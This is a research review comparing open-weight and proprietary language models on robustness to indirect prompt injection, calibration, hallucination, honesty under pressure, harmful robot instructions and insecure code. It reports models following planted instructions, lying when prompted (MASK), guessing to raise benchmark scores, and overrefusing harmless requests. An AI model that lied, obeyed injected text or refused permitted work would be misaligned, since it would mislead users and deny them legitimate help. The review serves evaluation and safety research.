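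Zou and colleagues then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models and compared the results with scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science exam. Attacks tended to succeed less often on more capable models, but the researchers judged that there was "minimal to no consistent correlation". The models o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was much more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust.

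The number of attempts also affects the success rate. With one attempt per scenario, attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the success rate was close to 100% for most models. A study that allows ten attempts would therefore find little difference between open-weight and proprietary models, even if they differed a lot on the first attempt.

A follow-up competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), collected about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models using only planted instructions. Attacks again worked somewhat less often on models with higher GPQA scores, but the correlation of −0.31 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.3). If the models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.74 to 0.29, which is compatible with capability reducing attack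 success fairly strongly or increasing it mildly.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that model family and training matter more than capability. Two proprietary models had the lowest and highest attack success rates, Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 8.5%, and all four open-weight models fell between them. One of them, Kimi K2, has about the same GPQA score as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but attacks on it succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

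Within a single family, capability may still improve robustness. From most to least capable, the three Claude models had attack success rates of 0.5% (Opus 4.5), 1.0% (Sonnet 4.5) and 1.3% (Haiku 4.5). Three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six, so this is only weak evidence.

The open-weight models did generally look weaker when Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model:

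| Model | Type | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open-weight | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Proprietary | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 45% |
| Kimi K2 (with reasoning) | Open-weight | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Proprietary | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Proprietary | 2.5% |

This test is harder on the less robust models because most of its attacks were developed against those models and had already succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition, so none of the attacks targeted it, which may account for part of its improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers asked companies to switch off any extra filters, so the proprietary scores mostly reflect the models and not the safeguards around them.

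A small panel can make differences like these look like an effect of openness. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested planted instructions on three open-weight models with 7B or 8B parameters, and attacks succeeded between 84% and 90% of the time. The rate was 56% for GPT-4o and 11% for Claude Sonnet 5. The raw gap between the open-weight and proprietary models is 53 points, but the two proprietary models also differ from each other by 45 points. The panel included no large open-weight model, so the study can't separate openness from size.

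In the follow-up competition, GPQA scores explained only about a tenth of the variance in attack success (0.31² ≈ 0.10). Adjusting for capability would therefore probably change any gap between open-weight and proprietary models in resisting planted instructions only modestly. The choice of developers to compare could change it much more. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the rerun attacks far better than Kimi K2, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova 1 Premier did worse than Kimi K2.

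## Do calibration, hallucination and honesty move with capability?

A model can mislead people even when nobody is attacking it. It may give a wrong answer very confidently, make up an answer instead of saying it doesn't know, or contradict under pressure what it says when asked neutrally. Tests of calibration, hallucination and honesty measure these failures, respectively. Whether scores on these tests rise with capability depends largely on the metric.

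### Two ways to score calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it gets about 70% of its answers right when its confidence is 70%.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues compared two metrics. Let *c* be the model's confidence in an answer, let *z* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *a* be the share of answers with confidence *c* that are right. The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error compares confidence with the share of right answers instead:

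$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(c - z)^2\big] \qquad\qquad \text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(a - c)^2\big]}$$

Lower is better for both. To see how they are related, take all the answers with the same confidence *c*. A share *a* of them are right, and each of those adds $(1-c)^2$ to the Brier score. The rest are wrong and add $c^2$ each. The average is

$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = a - 2ac + c^2 = (a-c)^2 + a(1-a)$$

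Averaging over all levels of confidence splits the Brier score in two:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a(1-a)\big]}_{\text{refinement term}}$$

The calibration term is the RMS calibration error squared. The refinement term doesn't contain *c* at all, except that *c* determines which answers go together. Three invented models, each with the same confidence in all its answers, show what this does:

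| Model | Answers right | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| C | 90% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B's Brier score is far worse because B is right less often. C is badly calibrated but still has a better Brier score than B. If A were proprietary and B open-weight, a study that used Brier scores to measure calibration would report a gap where none exists.

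Ren and colleagues found the same problem in real models. They measured both metrics on MMLU, reversed them so that higher meant better, and correlated them with accuracy:

| Models | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models | 0.955 | 0.201 |
| Base models | 0.986 | 0.025 |
| Image classifiers (on ImageNet) | 0.985 | 0.152 |

The pattern was similar on other datasets. Across models, the Brier score measures nearly the same thing as accuracy, while calibration error is almost unrelated to accuracy. Ren and colleagues recommend calibration error both for comparing models and for comparing techniques on one model, though they accept that the Brier score may work for comparing techniques.

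Calibration error also has a limitation, because it doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Model B's 60% confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help a user tell which answers are wrong. A model that was also right 60% of the time, but had 100% confidence in its right answers and 0% in its wrong ones, would be much more useful. Both models would have zero calibration error, and only the refinement term would differ, at 0.24 for B and 0 for the other model.

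Calibration seems to depend more on training after the base stage than on accuracy. In the same study, calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, according to OpenAI results reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers.

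They also explain why base models tend to be calibrated. Base training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that occurs. If the model gives some group of likely texts too much probability overall, scaling that group down a little improves its training score, so training that works properly removes the excess. Even a weak model can be calibrated this way if it is flexible enough to make the correction. Later training has other goals, such as pleasing users, that do nothing to preserve calibration.

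### Stated confidence on very hard questions

Many tests ask the model to state its confidence as a number, a method that also works for proprietary models. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses this method and publishes an RMS calibration error for nearly every model.

The table below shows results for some models in use in 2026. Most come from an encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale AI's figures from February. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* and a blog post, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), give the accuracies for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their calibration errors are the ones listed at those accuracies on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*.

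| Model | Type | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 45.9 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary | 34.4 | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Proprietary | 31.6 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 25.3 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 24.4 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 21.6 | 72 |
| GLM-4.5 | Open-weight | 8.3 | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 5.7 | 83 |
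| Mistral Medium 3 | Proprietary | 4.5 | 77 |
| Nova Pro | Proprietary | 4.4 | 80 |

Average calibration error is much higher for the three open-weight models (76) than for the seven proprietary models (61). The gap is less clear among models of similar accuracy. Kimi K2.5's error is 17 points higher than GPT-5's but 5 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so the two proprietary models differ from each other more than either differs from Kimi. Llama 4 Maverick's error is 3 to 6 points higher than those of the two proprietary models closest to it in accuracy.

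On the questions without images, models with similar accuracy had even closer calibration errors. An August 2025 version of *Humanity's Last Exam* reports 14.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 78 for the open-weight DeepSeek-R1-0528, 15.4% and 78 for the open-weight Qwen3-235B, and 13.4% and 80 for the proprietary o3-mini.

These results look inconsistent with *Safetywashing*, because here calibration clearly improves with accuracy. Across the 53 entries with both scores on Scale Labs' leaderboard in late November 2026, the rank correlation between high accuracy and low calibration error is about 0.86.

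Much of this is arithmetic, because a model's calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. If a model states 90% confidence on every question and gets 5% right, its error is 85 percentage points. If a more knowledgeable model also states 90% every time but gets 45% right, its error is 45 points. The second model is no better at judging its own answers, but the test is so hard, and most models are so overconfident, that every extra right answer brings accuracy closer to confidence.

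Among the 11 entries with accuracy above 30%, the correlation is 0.22, which could easily be due to chance. The second and third entries both answer about 46% of the questions correctly, but one has a calibration error of 20 and the other 51. So strong models can differ greatly in calibration, and a comparison on this exam needs to match them on accuracy first.

The size of the errors also calls for some caution, because the organisers kept exact-answer questions only if several leading models got them wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On a benchmark made from those 200, the same model would have 80% confidence and no right answers. This selection most affects the models used as filters, and probably affects later models less.

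Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because a model that is confidently right can be marked wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Scale Labs has since announced a corrected version.

Scale AI found that o3 was more underconfident than earlier OpenAI models on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and that changing the prompt changed its calibration. A single prompt may therefore suit one developer's models better than another's.

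### Calibration is not the same as avoiding hallucination

Scale Labs treats a high calibration error combined with low accuracy as strong evidence of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error "is not a proper hallucination metric" and give two counterexamples. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, although it hallucinates every time. A model that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error and never hallucinates.

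The objection holds in general, but Scale Labs' reading is reasonable for the weakest models on its exam. A model with 5% accuracy would have a small calibration error if its average confidence were near zero. An error above 80 means the model gave many wrong answers with high confidence. The error doesn't measure whether the model would have declined to answer if the test had allowed it.

For base models, calibration and avoiding falsehoods can even conflict. Suppose the training text includes other people's birthdays but not one woman's. A base model that imitates the text will usually complete "her birthday is" with a date, and nearly every date is wrong. To avoid the error, it would have to answer "I don't know" more often than such answers appear in the text, so it would no longer match the text's frequencies. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this. If 20% of the birthdays in the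 training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to decline, but they argue that benchmarks discourage it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, one gives a little credit for "I don't know" and the other nine give none, so on those nine a guess can only help. A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 70, while an equally knowledgeable model that leaves the rest blank will score 60.

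The capability scores used for adjustment come from benchmarks that reward guessing, so a model that guesses looks more capable than it is. A comparison at equal scores may therefore pair a model that guesses with one that knows more but declines to answer more often.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can expect this score from answering:

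$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. With 50% it costs 1.

### Hallucination at equal accuracy

A benchmark from Artificial Analysis uses the 1-point penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, without search or other tools. The instructions said that admitting ignorance was better than answering wrongly. Another model sorted each answer into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). The main scores are

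$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often, on questions it failed to answer correctly, the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partial one.

Jackson and colleagues sort the models into four quadrants, relative to the rest of the panel:

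| | More reliable | Less reliable |
|---|---|---|
| **More knowledge** | Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1, Grok 4 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning), Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| **Less knowledge** | Claude 4.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 405B | Models that know little and guess often |

Hallucination does not simply fall as knowledge rises. If it did, two of the quadrants would be almost empty. The proprietary Claude 4.5 Haiku hallucinates much less than the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, though the two are about equally accurate. Haiku answers 16% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answers about 22 in 100 wrongly and has an index of −6. An equally accurate model that never declined to answer would get 84 in 100 wrong and have an index of −68.

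Among the open-weight models, accuracy rose with parameter count, but larger models didn't consistently hallucinate less. Llama 3.1 405B, an older open-weight model that trails newer models on general tests, scored better on the index than Kimi K2 Thinking and the proprietary Grok 4 Fast.

Results from 2026 weaken the case for a simple link between openness and hallucination. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 25.1% and a hallucination rate of 28.1% for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Per 100 questions, GLM-5.2 gave about 21 wrong answers, nearly the same number as Haiku, and 9 more right answers than Haiku. The two models are only roughly matched, but this comparison points the opposite way from the one with gpt-oss-120b.

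The table compares these two with some stronger proprietary models. Gemini 3 Pro's results come from *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, and Claude Fable 5.1's come from the September 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The figures for wrong answers, and the hallucination rates of Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, are calculated from the published scores.

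| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 25 | 21 | 28% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39 | 49 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 40 | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 73% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 are equally accurate, but their hallucination rates are 17 points apart. The metric also has a weakness, which the last row shows. Claude Fable 5.1 gives only slightly more wrong answers than GLM-5.2, but its hallucination rate is more than twice as high because the rate is calculated only over questions a model didn't answer correctly, and Fable has far fewer of them. Those questions are probably harder, too. Comparing the hallucination rates of a strong proprietary group and a weaker open-weight group can therefore make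 the proprietary models look worse than a user would find them.

Very weak models can also do well by declining to answer. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 study. The index, however, favors capable models even if they judge their own knowledge no better than weaker models do, because it depends partly on accuracy, as the Brier score does.

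The newest results show that the hallucination rate can change a lot without a similar change in knowledge. By 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Those scores imply an accuracy of about 59%. Gemini 3 Pro had been 5 points less accurate, with a hallucination rate of 88%. The new version of the benchmark leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the true gain in knowledge is probably larger. Greater knowledge still can't be the main reason for the lower hallucination rate, since Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate on the same questions, at 68%, and its scores imply a hallucination rate of about 69%.

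The three highest indexes on the new version belong to proprietary models from Google and Anthropic. Their lead reflects partly knowledge and partly how readily each model declines to answer.

The instructions may also affect the rates. They tell models to admit ignorance but don't specify how sure a model should be before it answers. A model that answers whenever it is 30% sure follows the instructions but loses points on average. Explicit confidence thresholds, as proposed by Kalai and colleagues, would help to distinguish models that misjudge what they know from models that interpret the instructions differently.

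### Lying as opposed to being wrong

A hallucination test doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes, since both produce a false statement. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two by counting a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief and is intended to make someone accept it as true. By "belief" they mean only the answer that a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another.

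MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test works in three steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. In separate neutral prompts, the researchers ask about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions to check that the answers fit together.
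3. Another model works out which value each response commits to, and a program compares the values.

If a model gives the correct figure, 11.4%, when asked neutrally but writes 4% in the press statement, it is accurate but has lied. If it gives 15% both times, it is inaccurate but honest. If its neutral answers disagree with one another, it has no belief to contradict. The researchers record that case separately, and do the same when a model avoids the question under pressure.

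The researchers left out prompts that claim new evidence, because these might change the model's belief rather than lead it to lie. They also left out obvious fiction and questions of opinion. The automated results matched the researchers' own labels on 86.4% of 150 hand-labelled examples, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate when asked neutrally but also to lie more. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with the honesty score, which is 1 minus the share of examples with a lie. The honesty correlation is well outside the range that chance usually produces with 27 models.

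Some of the negative correlation may come from scoring honesty over all examples, because a model can lie only about things it has a belief about. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 50% of the examples and a large one on 90%, and each lies in half of those cases. The small model lies on 25% of all examples and the large one on 45%. The large model looks 20 points less honest, although both are equally likely to lie when they have a belief. Counting only the examples on which a model has a belief would remove this effect.

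Better instruction-following may also partly explain this. Many pressure prompts in effect ask for a false statement, and a more capable model may comply more closely, much as *DecodingTrust* found that GPT-4 followed misleading instructions more closely than GPT-3.5 did. The model would still be dishonest towards whoever reads the press statement.

Under either explanation, greater capability didn't produce greater honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues attribute high honesty scores to design decisions and later training. They also made models somewhat more honest without making them larger, for example by adjusting a model's internal activity as it ran.

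The share of examples with a lie, for ten of the models they tested, shows no clear divide between open-weight and proprietary models:

| Model | Type at the time of the study | Examples with a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | Proprietary | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open-weight | 53.5% |
| o3-mini | Proprietary | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Proprietary | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 44.5% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | Proprietary | 43.5% |
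| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 42.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Proprietary | 33.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proprietary | 26.6% |

The proprietary models lied in 44.0% of examples on average and the open-weight models in 41.5%. Without Grok 2, the proprietary average falls to 40.8%, so which group lied less depends on that one model. A low rate of lying doesn't mean that a model usually told the truth under pressure, because models often avoided the question or had no consistent belief. None of the leading models the paper charts was plainly honest in more than 46% of examples.

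## Does the gap remain when models are matched on size, date or capability?

Most of the comparisons so far are between proprietary models and open-weight models that differed from them in several ways at once. A few studies come closer to an adjusted gap by holding one of those differences roughly constant, such as release date, size or the ability to do the task at all. Their results vary a lot. A large gap remains in a study of hospital robots, and a little under half of the gap remains in a test of factual knowledge. In a test of secure programming, open-weight and proprietary models don't separate into two groups.

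### Models released at the same time

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot. In each trial, the model received a description of a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor, a list of 11 things the robot could do, and one of 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another patient's medicine. The model had to either plan the robot's actions or refuse. The violation rate is the share of responses that GPT-5.4 judged to break any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

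The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones, a gap of 49 points and one of the largest in any study discussed here.

A model could get a low violation rate by refusing everything, so Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote each instruction as a harmless one. Across the 72 models, how often a model refused the harmless instructions had almost no correlation with its violation rate (−0.10). Excessive caution therefore can't explain most of the gap. It may have helped a few proprietary models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused 46% of the harmless instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 34%.

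Newer models tended to have lower violation rates in both groups. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.40 among proprietary models and −0.46 among open-weight ones. The trend lines were roughly parallel, with the proprietary line lower throughout, so proprietary models still did much better on average than open-weight models released at about the same time. Exceptions included GPT-3.5 Turbo, a proprietary model from January 2024 with a violation rate of 93%.

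Larger open-weight models also did better than smaller ones, with a rank correlation of −0.36. To separate size from date, Nakao and Takemoto fitted a regression to 45 of the open-weight models. In percentage points, it comes to

$$\text{violation rate} = 69.2 - 10.5\,s - 13.0\,d$$

where *s* is how far a model is above the average size of these models and *d* is how much newer it is than their average, both in standard deviations. Size is on a logarithmic scale, so each step multiplies the parameter count by the same factor.

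This regression estimates only how much size and date matter among open-weight models. It excludes proprietary models because their sizes are unknown, so it has no term for openness and doesn't estimate the gap adjusted for size and date.

We can still roughly estimate how different the proprietary models would have to be for size and date to explain the whole gap. The average violation rates are about 69% for open-weight models and 28% for proprietary ones, a gap of 41 points. If the proprietary models are one standard deviation newer, date accounts for 13 points, leaving 28 points. At 10.5 points per standard deviation, size would have to differ by 2.7 standard deviations to account for the rest. If one standard deviation is a fourfold difference in parameters, the proprietary models would need to be about 40 times as large as the typical open-weight model.

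That is plausible. If the typical open-weight model in the panel has about 10 billion parameters, the proprietary ones would need about 400 billion. Nakao and Takemoto also fitted a version that predicts the odds of a violation, which under the same assumptions would require only about an 11-fold difference in size. But several of the proprietary models are cheaper versions that may be quite small, and nobody knows whether the trend among open-weight models applies to them. The study therefore can't show whether any gap remains at equal size, though it does show that a large one remains at equal release dates.

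The choice of open-weight models matters too. Fourteen of the 46 are medical models, which other groups made by training Llama, Qwen and Gemma models further on medical material. This extra training doesn't seem to have raised violation rates overall. The medical models' rates were 3 points lower on average than those of the models they were built on, though only half of the 14 improved.

However, including them means counting closely related models twice. Most are versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, which date from 2024, so an older family gets extra weight in the open-weight median. The regression also looks more certain than it is, because 45 related models provide less information than 45 independent ones.

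Some of the violations may also have occurred because the models didn't understand that the instructions were harmful. Models tended to refuse instructions to steal supplies or smash equipment more often than instructions to change the settings on a medical device. A doctor might give an order to increase the oxygen supply on a life support machine, so a model needs some medical knowledge to recognize the danger. Nakao and Takemoto didn't measure general capability, so they couldn't test how much of the gap comes from differences in understanding.

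Wording the prompt more carefully wouldn't close the gap. Adding reminders to behave responsibly cut the average violation rate of the 17 worst models only from 90% to 85%.

### Models of similar size

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, left out the smaller open-weight models to make their comparison fairer. In their benchmark, the model writes a short overview of a random entry from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The overview must include three specific details, such as the occupation, birthplace and children of the actor Robin Williams. Each correct detail earns a point. Declining to answer earns one point out of three, and an answer about the wrong subject earns nothing. The score is the percentage of available points, adjusted for how hard the questions were.

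Robertson and colleagues compared all ten proprietary models with the seven open-weight models that had at least 235 billion parameters. The averages were 55.9% and 48.3%. Their published results also allow two other comparisons:

| Models compared | Open-weight average | Proprietary average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 open-weight, all 10 proprietary | 38.1 | 55.9 | 17.8 points |
| 7 large open-weight, all 10 proprietary | 48.3 | 55.9 | 7.6 points |
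| 7 large open-weight, 7 proprietary | 48.3 | 58.6 | 10.3 points |

Leaving out the smaller open-weight models removes more than half of the gap. But the proprietary group still includes GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are probably much smaller than their developers' main models. Leaving those three out as well, as in the last row, widens the gap by almost 3 points.

The benchmark's scoring also inflates the raw gap. A program that declined every question would score about 33%, which is higher than the scores of six of the 15 open-weight models and lower than that of every proprietary model. If those six had declined every question, the raw gap would have been 14 points instead of 18, without any increase in the models' knowledge.

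Models of the same size can differ in capability. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b falls below the 235-billion-parameter cut-off, yet it is level with Gemini 2.5 Flash on Epoch AI's index of general capability. On KGHaluBench, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 51.4%. This 10.8-point gap is larger than the gap between the open-weight and proprietary groups after the size restriction.

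The difference of 11 points may still have little to do with trustworthiness. The benchmark mostly rewards recall of obscure facts, and larger open-weight models tend to recall more of them, as the results on AA-Omniscience suggested. If Gemini 2.5 Flash is the larger model, it may store more of these facts. The two models also handled uncertainty differently, as gpt-oss-120b declined 39% of the questions and Gemini only 1%. To test whether models differ in honesty about their knowledge, a study would have to match them on factual knowledge, which neither parameter count nor a general index measures well.

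### Programs that work but aren't secure

Researchers can also account for ability by testing the code that models write. A program can work and still let an attacker in, so researchers can first check whether it works and then attack it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models this way. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, and the prompts didn't mention security.

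They used two measures. Let *F* be the share of a model's programs that work, and *S* the share that both work and withstand the attack. Then

$$\text{functionality-security gap} = F - S \qquad\qquad \text{conditional vulnerability rate} = \frac{F - S}{F}$$

The functionality-security gap is the share of all programs that work but are insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that are insecure. Three invented models show how the measures differ:

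| Model | Programs that work | Work and are secure | Functionality-security gap | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 63% | 0.27 | 30% |
| B | 60% | 42% | 0.18 | 30% |
| C | 60% | 33% | 0.27 | 45% |

The same share of A's and B's working programs are insecure, and A has the wider functionality-security gap only because more of its programs work. A and C have the same gap, but a larger share of C's working programs are insecure. This share, the conditional rate, therefore removes more of the effect of capability than the gap does.

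The choice of measure changes how much Google appears to have improved. About 69% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's programs worked, compared with 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The functionality-security gap hardly changed, from about 0.31 to 0.28, and Santos de Moura and colleagues present Google as the exception to a general improvement. But dividing the gap by the share of programs that worked shows that the proportion of working programs that were insecure fell from about 44% to 30%.

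Neither measure completely removes the effect of capability. A weak model's working programs come mostly from the easier tasks, which may contain fewer security traps, or more obvious ones. Avoiding a trap also takes knowledge. The conditional rate compares models on the tasks where they succeeded, which isn't quite the same as comparing equally capable models.

The 32 models came from two proprietary families (OpenAI's and Google's) and five open-weight ones (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax). Among the newest flagship models, the functionality-security gap ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best result, to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the worst. Both models are proprietary, and all five open-weight flagships fall between them.

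Improvement over time also didn't differ consistently between open-weight and proprietary models. Over three successive releases, the gap narrowed by 4 to 9 points in the open-weight families, 17.5 points for OpenAI and 3 points for Google, though Google's change could be due to chance.

The groups did differ on one type of weakness. Many websites give a logged-in user a signed token, and a program that receives one should check that it was signed with the expected method. Insecure programs also accepted other signing methods. All the proprietary model series improved on this check, but none of the open-weight series improved comparably.

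This difference could be real or due to chance. Santos de Moura and colleagues looked closely at 16 types of weakness, some of which rest on only one or two tasks. If openness made no difference, the two proprietary families would have a 1 in 21 chance of being the two most improved of the seven on any given type. The chance of this happening on at least one of 16 independent types is about 54%.

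DeepSeek released two open-weight models together, V4 Pro and the much smaller V4 Flash, so comparing them holds the developer constant. V4 Flash wrote almost as many working programs as V4 Pro, but its functionality-security gap was 6 points wider. Two open-weight models from the same company can therefore be about equally good at writing working code and still differ in security.

Z.ai's GLM 4.7 and the smaller GLM 4.7 Flash had similar functionality-security gaps, because the Flash model produced fewer working programs and fewer secure ones, by about the same amount. An equal gap over fewer working programs means that a larger share of those programs is insecure, as with models A and C in the invented example. The conditional rate therefore suggests that the Flash model is less secure in particular, whereas Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that it is only weaker overall.

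#### Why an earlier study found a split

*Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study using the same tasks, found a clear divide between open-weight and proprietary models. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, it followed four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. The functionality-security gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not significantly for Llama.

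The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. Cannavale and colleagues measured a fall from 0.36 to 0.14 for GPT, and the newer study measured a fall from 0.30 to 0.13. The earlier study's result for Llama 4 Scout (0.296) is close to the newer study's result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The studies disagree mainly because of which model families they chose. When Llama is the only open-weight family, nobody can tell an effect of openness from an effect of how Meta trained Llama.

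The newer panel has a similar weakness, since it leaves out Claude and Llama because the earlier study had covered them. Those two families had the lowest and highest average violation rates in the hospital-robot study, so adding them might restore a difference between the open-weight and proprietary averages. The newer study is good evidence against a consistent divide, but with only two proprietary families it can't rule out a moderate difference in averages.

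### One open-weight model near the frontier

Some of the strongest claims about a remaining gap concern a single model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, but that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous tasks it received. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish testing it on cybersecurity.

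The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in more detail. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall capability close to GPT-5.2's, from December 2025, and its cybersecurity capability close to Claude Opus 4.6's, from February 2026. AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity tasks. Opus 4.6 is therefore a better match for GLM-5.2 than the newer models in SaferAI's comparison, and CAISI included Opus 4.6 in its safeguard tests.

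How often GLM-5.2 refused depended on what CAISI asked for:

- On 30 cybersecurity requests with a plainly malicious purpose, it refused most, even when CAISI used published jailbreaks.
- On 10 tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), it never refused.
- On sensitive biology questions, it answered more often than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models.

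So SaferAI's result that GLM-5.2 refused nothing doesn't hold for every kind of harmful request. The model seems to refuse requests more for stated bad intentions than for dangerous work. Refusing exploit work also may not make a model more trustworthy, because security teams build exploits to test their own systems. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the attack by OpenAI's agents.

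GLM-5.2 did well at resisting planted instructions. CAISI put instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to try to take over an agent running on the model, and no publicly available attack succeeded. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the US proprietary ones. A model can therefore be far behind its proprietary counterparts on refusing exploit work but only somewhat behind on resisting planted instructions.

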